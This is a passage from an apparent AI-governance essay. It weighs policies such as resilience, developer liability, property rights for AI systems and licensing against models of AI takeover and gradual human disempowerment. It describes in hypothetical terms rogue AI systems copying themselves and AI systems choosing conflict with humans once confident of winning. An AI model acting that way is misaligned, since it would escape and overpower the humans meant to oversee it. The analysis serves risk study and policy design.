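A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an 18% chance of an AI disaster that nobody is directing, with a 5% chance that humanity never recovers from it, and a separate 2% chance of a takeover that allows no recovery. The total chance of permanent loss is

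0.18 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.029.

If better preparation cuts the 5% to 1%, the total falls only from 2.9% to about 2.2%, because preparation doesn't change the risk of takeover. If takeovers were much rarer, the same preparation would remove most of the danger.

Preparation can also make a takeover less likely, which the calculation leaves out. Clean indoor air weakens an engineered virus whether a person or an AI releases it, and well-defended computers give a rogue system fewer places to copy itself. But air filters and spare power lines do nothing against gradual disempowerment. People would need institutions that still depended on them or answered to them, and resilience doesn't ensure this, since an efficient government that no longer needed its citizens might be very resilient.

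### Giving companies and AI systems something to lose

Legal liability makes a company pay for the harm its systems cause. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety rule. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The victim of an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion might then not have to prove that the developer was careless.

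Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion considers a release that would earn it $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion (1% of its worth), which is less than the $10 billion it would earn, so it gains by going ahead. After human extinction, there would be no court to hold anyone liable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

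Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that the systems have something to lose in a conflict with humans. A slowdown in AI development could strengthen this incentive to avoid conflict, because a model that expects to stay in service longer has more future trade to lose. On the capability-centred account, the incentive disappears once a system is confident of winning, and any wealth it has earned by then makes winning easier.

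The same rights could speed up gradual disempowerment. If AI systems owned 1% of all wealth and their holdings grew by 10% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of all wealth after about 70 years, without breaking a law or a contract. Taxes or limits on ownership could prevent this, but tighter limits would also leave the systems with less to lose by fighting. People who think the danger lies in interaction could therefore favor or oppose such rights, depending on whether they mainly fear war or a peaceful loss of influence.

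### Concentrating capability in a few firms

Strict licensing could leave only a few companies able to build the most advanced AI. On the capability-centred account, this is mostly an advantage. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of refusing to put a dangerous system in charge, the chance that all refuse is about 35% with ten developers but 73% with three. Inspectors would also have fewer companies to watch.

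On the interaction-centred account, the same policy could increase the danger. Three companies might supply the models that advise most governments, banks and newspapers, so one model's error could affect many institutions at once. Their owners would also have enormous bargaining power over everyone else, including the officials who regulate them.

Letting anyone download the strongest models has roughly the opposite effects. It spreads power and lets more people build their own defences, but nobody can recall a model once thousands have copied it. Someone who thinks a single sufficiently capable system could end human control may see this as the worst policy available, while someone who mainly fears domination by a few companies may see it as one of the better ones, at least while the models remain too weak to cause a catastrophe.

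Governments could reduce the conflict by separating the right to train a model from the power that comes with selling it. They could license a few closely inspected developers, require them to serve all customers on equal terms, and forbid critical institutions from relying on the same model for every check. The developers would still have the strongest systems for their own use, so the rules would have to cover internal use as well as sales.
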